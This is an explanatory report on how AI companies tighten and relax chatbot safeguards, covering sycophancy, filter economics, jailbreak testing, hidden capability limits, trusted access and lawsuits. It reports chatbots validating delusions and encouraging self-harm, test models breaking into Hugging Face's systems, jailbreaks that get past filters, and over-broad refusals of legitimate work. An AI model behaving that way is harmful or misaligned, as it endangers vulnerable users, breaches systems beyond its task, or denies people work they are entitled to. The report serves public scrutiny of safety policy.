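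The dates partly support Altman's account. OpenAI had released the improved model 11 days before his post and parental controls at the end of September, and it was testing the system for moving sensitive messages. But better detection can't explain why OpenAI brought back GPT-4o and made GPT-5 warmer in August, within eight days of GPT-5's launch. Those changes came well before the improvements, and OpenAI's stated reason was that users had asked for them.

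Even more accurate detection would find only people who already show signs of a crisis, but a chatbot that agrees with everything might help cause a crisis in someone who showed none. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, were the most vulnerable to constant validation. Most of them would look like ordinary users until something went wrong, so the chatbot's default tone is also a safeguard for them.

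The likeliest account combines the two. Falling behind on usage gave OpenAI a reason to loosen in the autumn of 2025, and better detection let it do so at a lower risk than in the spring. How much lower is uncertain, and so is whether OpenAI would have waited if the October results had been poor. The company holds records that could settle much of this:

| Evidence | If usage goals drove the loosening | If better detection did |
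|---|---|---|
| Records of the decision | Managers set the date before they had distress results | Managers waited for the results |
| Trials of warmer versions | Launched despite worse answers to people in distress | Launched only if those answers were no worse |
| Who got the warmer tone | Everyone, including people the system had flagged | People it had not flagged |
| Outcomes for people the detector missed | Nobody checked, or the launch went ahead anyway | Checked before the launch and no worse |

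The outcomes for missed cases matter most to users, whatever the motive was. OpenAI could measure them by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations that the detector had classified as safe. Because crises are rare, the sample would need to be large or concentrate on heavy users. An outside evaluator would also need the return rate from each trial to see how much safer answers reduced usage.

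### Personality settings in 2026

OpenAI has mostly responded to complaints about coldness by letting users choose the chatbot's tone. Users have been able to pick tones such as Friendly, Candid or Efficient since November 2025, and to turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down since December. OpenAI also made the default more conversational in January 2026, and in March it cut caveats and dead ends that interrupted conversations.

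By contrast, another update in March reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which invite the user to keep chatting. A company that cared only about conversation length would have kept these phrases, although they may also have irritated users enough to drive them away.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates users' attachment to the model, because free users had no access to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly over the newer model's colder personality, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal. In announcing it, OpenAI also promised to address "overly cautious or preachy" answers, so it was still loosening safeguards while withdrawing the riskiest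 model.

Training a chatbot to have an optional personality can change how it behaves when that personality is switched off. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures while training a playful ChatGPT style called Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy setting as with it. OpenAI withdrew the style in March. The effects of rewarding warmth or agreement could spread in the same way, so offering a friendly setting doesn't guarantee that the default stays as careful as before.

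### Safety routing and measures of distress in 2026

OpenAI has kept ChatGPT's ability to move sensitive messages to a safer model, but has withdrawn a similar feature built for convenience. ChatGPT used to switch to a slower reasoning model when a question seemed hard. OpenAI ended this for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan in December 2025, and for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026. When it made the second change, it said ChatGPT could still switch models automatically for safety. Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert if its systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of suicide.

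The newest safeguard lets ChatGPT keep short, temporary notes about signs of danger in earlier conversations, so that it is not misled by a later request that seems innocent on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, on the default model at the time, the notes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases where the danger was to others. Without the starting rates, it is hard to know how many failures remain, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

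OpenAI also tested whether the notes made ordinary chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference either way. This is some of the best evidence for Altman's argument, because it suggests that a well-targeted safeguard doesn't have to make a chatbot less popular. It does not show that the warmer default is safe for people the system fails to detect.

OpenAI's published estimates of how many users are in distress date from October 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reports more than 900 million weekly users and describes new tests that simulate long conversations, but neither it nor the May post updates those estimates. If the old rates still held, more than 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million would show heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The rates may have changed in either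 direction since OpenAI relaxed its limits. OpenAI warned that changes in its methods could make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones, but it could address this by applying one fixed method to samples of conversations from before and after it relaxed the limits.

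## Why do developers launch with strict filters and relax them later?

OpenAI began with a ChatGPT that was too agreeable and made it more careful after people came to harm. Developers have lately worked in the opposite order with filters against hacking and biological weapons. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a new flagship model with filters they expected to block too much, and told customers they would refine them later. Starting strict makes sense if a single dangerous request that gets through could do far more harm than thousands of needless refusals.

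### When it pays to block a request

A developer rarely knows whether a request is harmful, but it can estimate the chance, p. Answering a harmless request is worth m to the developer, mostly because satisfied customers keep paying. Answering a harmful one costs it ℓ, through lawsuits, lost trust or new restrictions. If blocking brings neither gain nor loss, answering is worth (1 − p)m − pℓ on average. The developer does better to block when that amount is negative, which happens when:

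p > m/(m + ℓ)

If m is $0.10 and ℓ is $10,000, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. Near that cut-off, the developer blocks roughly 100,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. A filter that seems absurdly strict to users can therefore still make financial sense for the developer.

Society may want an even stricter filter than the developer does. Suppose a harmless answer is worth 20 cents to society, including the user's own benefit, and a harmful one does $1 million of damage. Society would then want the filter to block any request with more than about a 1 in 5 million chance of being harmful. Answering a request with a 1 in 500,000 chance earns the developer 8 cents on average but costs society $1.80. The developer would choose society's cut-off only if a harmful answer cost the developer $500,000.

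These amounts are invented, and nobody can reliably estimate the harm of helping someone build a weapon. But the formula shows why a developer might move a cut-off after launch.

The developer may learn more about the model. Suppose it first sees a 10% chance that the model can give real help with a weapon, in which case each harmful answer would cost it $100,000. The expected loss per harmful answer is then the $10,000 above. If further tests lower that chance to 1%, ℓ falls to $1,000 and the cut-off rises to 1 in 10,000, so the developer has a good reason to loosen the filter even with the same classifier.

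A rival can have a similar effect by giving frustrated customers an alternative. If one needless refusal in 1,000 drives away a customer worth $240, each needless refusal costs the developer another 24 cents on average. Its cut-off for refusing a request then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 29,000, although the danger has not changed.

A stricter filter is easier to justify when blocked requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much as the stronger one's, a needless block loses only 2 cents, and the best cut-off drops to 1 in 500,000. This assumes the weaker model is no use to an attacker.

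### Better sorting can also let more through

Suppose a crude classifier can't tell one biology question from another. If 20 out of a million questions are harmful, the average risk is 1 in 50,000. That is above the developer's cut-off of 1 in 100,000, so the developer blocks them all.

A better classifier divides the same questions into 850,000 everyday questions about health and schoolwork, one of which is harmful, and 150,000 research questions, 19 of which are harmful. The developer can now answer the everyday questions and keep blocking the research questions, of which about 1 in 7,900 is harmful.

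| Filter | Questions blocked | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Crude classifier, cut-off of 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Better classifier, same cut-off | 150,000 | 1 |
| Crude classifier, cut-off of 1 in 40,000 | 0 | 20 |

The better classifier blocks 85% fewer requests at the same cut-off, but it lets one more harmful request through. A developer that starts by blocking a whole subject can hardly avoid such an increase, because the original block already stops almost every harmful request. The improvement is worth $75,000 to the developer but loses society about $830,000, because even a risk of 1 in 850,000 is above society's cut-off.

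Raising the cut-off with the old classifier is much worse, since all 20 harmful requests get through.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Before its strictest launch, Anthropic had kept a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected security teams and providers of critical software, so that defenders could repair their systems first, under an initiative it described in *Project Glasswing* (2026).

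In early June, CyberScoop still reported that Anthropic would not release models of this class to the public because safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

Better safeguards explain at least part of the change. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But the company also had reasons to hurry. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, and it had confidentially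 filed to list its shares just over a week earlier.

Anthropic wrote that it had tuned Fable 5's classifiers conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. When a classifier blocked a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead, and the user saw a notice.

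That percentage helps explain why a company would launch with a filter it considers too broad. If all sessions are equally valuable and a fallback makes a session worthless, a filter that affects 5% of them loses as much value in 20 weeks as a complete delay loses in one week. The actual loss is smaller because the user still gets an answer. In the earlier model of early release, a developer that waits gives up a whole period's profit. A strict filter lets it collect most of that profit while it works to recover the rest.

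Strict filters affect some users more than others, though. Anthropic diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, so a biology student would have seen fallbacks constantly, while a programmer might never have seen one.

Anthropic had become less sure where the danger began. In its *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both models, it judged that the underlying model fell short of the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than with earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up the work of well-funded expert teams. Both p and ℓ in the formula had become harder to estimate, and the possible losses were larger.

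A wide safety margin also helps against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get the model to do only one thing it would normally refuse. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may get answers only to requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In Anthropic's tests of the hacking filters, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a whole range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. The filters did less well at letting harmless requests through. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

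### The limits that users could not see

Fable 5 had a fourth restriction, on work towards building other leading AI models, such as designing chips or setting up the computing systems that train them. At first Anthropic did not tell users when it applied. According to the original system card wording, preserved on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), Anthropic would make the model's answers less effective rather than switch to a fallback, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

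The policy was public, in a paragraph of a 319-page document, but users could not tell whether a particular answer was deliberately poor. Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes protests from people who often disagree, including critics of Anthropic's closed models and safety specialists who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in such an underhand way.

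Anthropic gave in by the next day. It announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and hacking requests already did, and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff".

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for using a hidden safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can be narrower, which let it ship quickly with very few false positives.

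A visible refusal tells attackers that an attempt has failed, so they can reword the request until one works. Without that signal, they take much longer to work out what the filter allows. An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its filters.

But a hidden false positive also costs the user more. Someone who sees a refusal can ask another model, while someone who gets a quietly weakened answer may build on it. If that wastes an hour of an engineer's time, worth $100, a false positive costs about $100 instead of 10 cents. With ℓ still at $10,000, the best cut-off would be about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000. A hidden filter should therefore require a much higher probability of harm before it acts. Anthropic aimed for a narrow filter, but users could not check how narrow it was or report mistakes they never saw.

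The protest changed only how visible the restriction was. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. The company kept it and later gave Claude Opus 5.5 similar classifiers.

### The August update for biology

Anthropic loosened the biology filter on 6 August, about two months after the launch. Fable 5 had been unavailable for nearly three weeks of that time because of a US government order. Anthropic reported that the new filter reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

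To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block and describe harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The new version is better at separating harmful uses from harmless ones, an improvement the company had promised at launch. Anthropic had also explained that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

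Anthropic's diagram, however, also shows that the filter's boundary has moved closer to the dangerous requests, leaving a thinner safety margin. In June the company justified the wide margin by saying that "fewer genuinely harmful requests would be missed". By the same reasoning, a thinner margin means more harmful requests will be missed, unless the classifier has improved enough to compensate.

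The filter may have improved enough, but Anthropic published no miss rate for either version. It said it had checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could serve good or bad ends. "Generally" could mean 95% or 99.9% of the time. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, a filter would miss 50 at the first rate and one at the second.

Publishing how often a filter misses dangerous requests need not help attackers. Anthropic could have run both filters on the same set of such requests, including disguised ones, and published the percentage each missed while keeping the requests secret. It published a similar figure when it tightened its hacking filter. After Amazon researchers found a way past that filter in June, the company reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. For the loosening in August, it gave a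 number only for the fallbacks that users would no longer see.

Anthropic loosened its safeguards further on 1 September with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity in each session. This reduction may also reflect both more accurate sorting and a change in what Anthropic permits. In June, Anthropic had listed searching for security flaws among the ambiguous requests that its filter blocked. Its later help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, gives exploits, malware and attack tools as examples of what the filter covers, which may mean that searches for flaws now go through more often.

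Customers were pressing for narrower filters. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Axios concluded that Anthropic was doing many new things to keep its customers. Anthropic had announced its plan to narrow the filters before the complaints arrived, so customer pressure can't be the whole explanation, but it may have affected how soon and how much the company narrowed them.

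By November, the public filters seemed to have little effect on the model's usefulness in at least one area of science. Anthropic's page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public version, with its safeguards on, scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while the version of the same model for approved organisations scored 75.3%. These scores average results across many kinds of science, so the filters could still make the model much less useful to a virologist.

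### Who pays for a blocked request

A developer that earns nothing from a blocked request has a financial reason to avoid false positives. Anthropic's billing rules weaken that reason for some subjects. When the filter blocks a request before any answer appears, customers still pay for the request if it concerns biology, distillation or the development of leading AI models, but not if it concerns other subjects, such as hacking. If the filter interrupts an answer partway, they pay for the request and whatever the model had already written. They also pay for any fallback answer from a weaker model, at that model's price, minus a credit for part of the cost of switching.

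Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which sets out the same rule for other models, adds, without giving rates, that false positives were rarest in these subjects as of September 2026.

Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text). A 2,000-token question therefore costs 2 cents, and trying 10,000 variations costs $200. That might deter a casual attacker but not a government's weapons programme. Charging for access could be a stronger deterrent if it forces attackers to use payment methods that the developer can trace.

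An honest scientist who submits 100,000 tokens of research notes pays $1 if the request is wrongly blocked, then pays again for the fallback. These sums are small, and unhappy customers can leave. But a developer that charges for refusals earns some income from its own mistakes, so the case for publishing false positive rates is stronger for the subjects where it charges for refusals than for the others.

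### OpenAI's slower release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI both delayed GPT-6 Astra and launched it with strict filters. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections.

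Some of that delay was due to concern about the model's own conduct. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after other models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Filtering customers' requests would not have removed that risk, which existed before the model had any customers.

Even after the delay, OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. ChatGPT users might be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task would stop.

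The release on 3 September began with selected organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A few days are enough to catch an obvious fault, such as a filter that blocks ordinary programming, but not to learn much about rare misuse. OpenAI first gave the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

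OpenAI published test results for one layer of Astra's protection, the model's own training to refuse forbidden requests. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests about hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past Astra's training, before any classifier had examined it. If OpenAI later relaxes Astra's filters, outsiders will have a baseline for comparison, at least for this layer.

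OpenAI also varied the filter by user. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes training Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from people the company had flagged as potentially high risk. This fits the blocking rule, because the same question is more likely to be harmful from an account with a suspicious history. The accuracy of the flags then matters a great deal, since a wrongly flagged user faces a stricter model every day.

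The two companies' choices overlapped. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months before it launched Fable 5, and both companies launched before their filters were precise. But delay could put a company at a visible disadvantage to its competitors. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra, and the investor Gavin Baker called the timing "quite a flex".

### Trusted access

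Relaxing a filter for everyone is an imprecise way to help virologists, because it also helps anyone who can pose as one. Trusted access relaxes the filter only for vetted users, so developers can keep the public filter strict.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 virology questions from the public is harmful, but only 1 in a million from laboratories that the developer has checked. If the developer blocks a group's questions when more than 1 in 100,000 are harmful, it should block the public's questions and answer the laboratories'. A better classifier could not achieve this if the harmful and harmless questions were worded identically.

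*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that biology particularly needs this approach. Software still can't reliably predict what a new biological design will do, so a filter that examines only content will miss new threats. The paper proposes rules modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules, with more weight on verifying and monitoring users. Universities and other research institutions would vouch for their own scientists.

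Anthropic and OpenAI each run programmes for security specialists and for life scientists:

| Programme | Developer | Who can get in | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Selected defenders and infrastructure providers | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 without the hacking filters |
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic | Security teams that apply | Looser hacking filters, in three tiers since October 2026 |
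| Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI | Approved applicants | Looser hacking filters |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic | Approved life-science organisations | Looser biology filters |
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | OpenAI | Selected institutions with service agreements | A less restricted version of its services |

Biologists had to wait longer than security teams for access from Anthropic. The company wrote in June that some biomedical researchers could join a programme "in the coming weeks", but in August it still described Fable 5 as unusable for professional biology research. According to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Anthropic announced both of its verification programmes alongside Mythos 5.1 at the start of September.

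Checking a customer once is not enough, because an employee of an approved laboratory might have bad intentions, or someone might steal the laboratory's password. Either person would face weaker filters than the public does. Anthropic therefore requires most users of its Mythos models to let it store their traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some laboratories and companies with confidential work may find that condition harder to accept than the filters.

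### The developer as gatekeeper

Critics object that trusted access lets a private company decide who may use the most capable tools. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argues that Fable 5's safety features changed access to leading AI in a way not seen with earlier language models. An applicant who is turned down may fall behind a competitor who is approved.

Defenders of these programmes can answer that medical research would lose a useful tool if nobody got looser filters, and that attackers would get them too if everybody did. That is a good argument for vetting users, but the developer need not do it. Under the proposal by Feldman and colleagues, research institutions would do part of the vetting.

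The blocking rule suggests one reason to involve outsiders, which is that a developer may be tempted to vet its best customers least carefully. A drug company's question may be worth $5 to the developer instead of 10 cents, which raises the developer's cut-off to 1 in 2,000. The developer would then answer without a check even if the chance of harm were 1 in 10,000, the same as for a question from the unchecked public. If the answer were worth $10 to society, society's cut-off would be 1 in 100,000, and the check would have to come first.

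### Researchers without an institution

Vetting also favours large organisations. If checking an applicant costs the developer $500, a company that spends $1 million a year on the developer's models brings in that much revenue within hours. A doctoral student with a $20 monthly subscription would take just over two years, so the developer has little commercial reason to vet the student, who may be equally trustworthy.

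OpenAI acknowledges on its page for the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. But the programme is open only to selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements, which excludes most people working alone.

Developers have tried to reduce the disadvantage. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic offered grants for finding and repairing flaws in widely used open-source projects, whose maintainers often have little money. It also sells Claude Security, a tool built on its public models. People used the tool to repair more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Small teams can therefore benefit from AI-assisted repairs without access to Mythos.

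Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists. These help scientists whose main obstacle is money, but they don't loosen a filter. The August update did more for students and doctors, whose everyday questions now go through. An independent virologist gained little from either, because virology remained blocked and Anthropic's life-sciences programme is for organisations.

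### Filters that hold back rivals

The most awkward objection is to filters that protect the developer's own business. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for its own work on leading AI while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the hidden limits strengthened the case of those who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly.

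A similar conflict could arise in biology. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments and plans to start its own drug programmes. It would then be developing drugs while deciding which other drug researchers may use its strongest models. The company told Reuters that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, and it has said it wants to work on diseases that traditional firms find unprofitable, so direct competition may be limited.

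Anthropic defends the limit on AI development as a safety measure. It worries about speeding up other developers whose models would be just as dangerous but might have weaker safeguards, though it says it is unsure how serious this risk is. It adds that its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and that the filter should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

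Both motives may be real, and here they favor the same choice. Outsiders bear most of the harm when a biology filter misses something, so the developer is likely to block too little. But it is likely to block too much when a request would help a rival, because it bears much of the loss itself. Suppose an honest answer is worth $1 to the developer and $2 to society, while helping a rival costs the developer $1,000 in lost business and society only $100 in added risk. The developer would block a request if the chance of helping a rival were above about 1 in 1,000, but blocking would benefit society only if that chance were above about 1 in 50.

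Anthropic could distinguish the two motives by making an exception for developers whose safeguards are as strong as its own, since it says it is concerned about developers that lack them. Its help pages explain how security teams and life-science organisations can apply for looser filters, but include no application process for AI developers.

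## When do scandals and lawsuits bring safeguards back?

Anthropic abandoned Fable 5's hidden limits within a day of protests by researchers and customers with large audiences. People harmed by chatbots, some of them children, rarely have that kind of influence, but companies have still restricted their products to protect them. In late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI gave up a plan for erotic conversations in ChatGPT, xAI limited the pictures its chatbot Grok would make of real people, and Character.AI stopped teenagers from chatting freely with its characters.

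### ChatGPT's adult mode

In September 2025 OpenAI promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and said it was building a system to predict users' ages. Four weeks later Sam Altman announced that the company would allow erotica for verified adults, starting in December. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) cites the two announcements as evidence that self-regulation is not enough.

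OpenAI missed the December date for ChatGPT's "adult mode". According to *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again* (Ekpotu, 2026), Altman's "code red" had moved staff to other work on ChatGPT, and the delay also gave the company more time for its age checks. In March OpenAI postponed the feature again, saying it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but was concentrating on improvements that would benefit more users.

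When OpenAI briefed its council of eight outside wellbeing experts in January, they unanimously opposed its planned adult mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and minors to gain access to the mode. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead.

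At one point, OpenAI's age check mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that ChatGPT had 100 million users under 18 each week, so about 12 million minors could have passed as adults. A stricter check would have mistaken more adults for minors. For example, if a stricter setting missed only 2% of minors but misjudged 10% of adults, then with 800 million adult users, 80 million would have had to prove their age.

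OpenAI shelved the feature in late March without setting a new date. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that some employees doubted the feature fitted the company's mission, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. OpenAI said it first wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

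The advisers' unanimous opposition did not stop the project in January. It ended only after investors had objected too, which suggests the investors had more influence, but the engineers' difficulties may have been just as important. OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, that week, which makes what it said about its priorities believable. But priorities alone don't explain why the company now wanted to study emotional attachment, which had worried its advisers.

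### Grok and pictures of real people

People can use Grok in its own app or on the social network X, where a user could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and everyone could see the result. In May 2025 the researcher Kolina Koltai noticed that Grok produced sexual images in response to requests such as "take off her clothes", according to Michigan Public (2026). That summer xAI added a "spicy mode" to the app.

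Such requests became a scandal at the end of the year. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people presented as women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more. According to reported internal documents cited in the paper, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

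Ofcom (2026), the British regulator for online safety, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January. Ireland's regulator was meanwhile discussing the reports with the European Commission, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). The restrictions then came in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Regulators | Restrictions on Grok |
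|---|---|---|
| Week of 5 January | Ofcom questions X | Users who don't pay reportedly lose photo editing on X |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X | None |
| 14 January | California discloses an investigation | X announces limits for all users, hours later |
| By October | Ofcom is still investigating X | The standalone app blocks pornographic images for UK users |

Under the rules announced in January, Grok's account on X would no longer, for any user, edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X would also stop people from generating such pictures from scratch, but only in countries where they were illegal. Only paying users could still create or edit images of any kind, which gave people a reason to subscribe. In a statement quoted by Newswav, X said this restriction would help it hold abusers accountable.

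The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the limits covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok assistant within X. The next morning, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear. Reuters later found that Grok produced sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

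British law covers chatbots only partly, so Ofcom could not investigate how people created images in the standalone app. Ofcom said in October that the company restricted the app anyway after talks with the regulator. The company later stopped companion characters such as "Ani" from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By October it had not issued even a provisional decision on X, and Vergnolle describes the European Commission's investigation as still open in December. The prospect of a penalty had led to changes in Grok within days, but eleven months later neither regulator had imposed one over the images.

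### Character.AI's limits on teenagers

Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play invented characters, restricted teenagers' use after about a year of lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide minutes after talking to one of the chatbots. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) also describes a suit by two Texas families, who alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

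In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began questioning seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in October that a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had kept flirting with a reporter who said she was a child.

On 29 October Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit as the date approached. They could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company said it made the change partly because of questions from regulators.

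Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called this a "good first step" but asked how the company would check ages. She also pointed out that the features that make people dependent on the characters remained, including for adults. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that teenagers who lost their companions too quickly might harm themselves (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*). As with GPT-4o, users' attachment made a risky product harder to withdraw. Here the concern was users' safety as well as the company's sales, and the transition lasted less than four weeks.

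### The wrongful-death suits against OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that the company's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT were but did not end them, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, OpenAI published plans for better blocking and easier access to emergency services, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks later.

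ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version for 13- to 17-year-olds, took almost a year. It has stricter limits on sexual and violent material, reminds teenagers to take breaks and lets parents set hours when the chatbot is unavailable. OpenAI also extended its alerts to parents, which already covered conversations about suicide, to include violence and eating disorders. According to The Insider's *OpenAI запускает отдельную версию ChatGPT для подростков*, the company said the delay arose because it had to weigh teenagers' privacy against the severity of the possible harm.

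The same article describes a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The teenage attacker had told ChatGPT about violent intentions months earlier. OpenAI blocked the account but did not contact the police, and victims' families have sued.

The new protections may not work well. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026) reports that in October Common Sense Media found some of the guardrails OpenAI had promised for ChatGPT for Teens did not work as described. At the launch, outside experts complained that OpenAI had not published how often its age prediction was wrong, according to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*. If it still mistook 12% of minors for adults, about one in eight teenagers who gave a false age would get the adult chatbot.

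Another family is suing OpenAI over a death that came after it introduced its first parental controls. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted them (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). OpenAI sends alerts only to parents who have linked their accounts to their child's.

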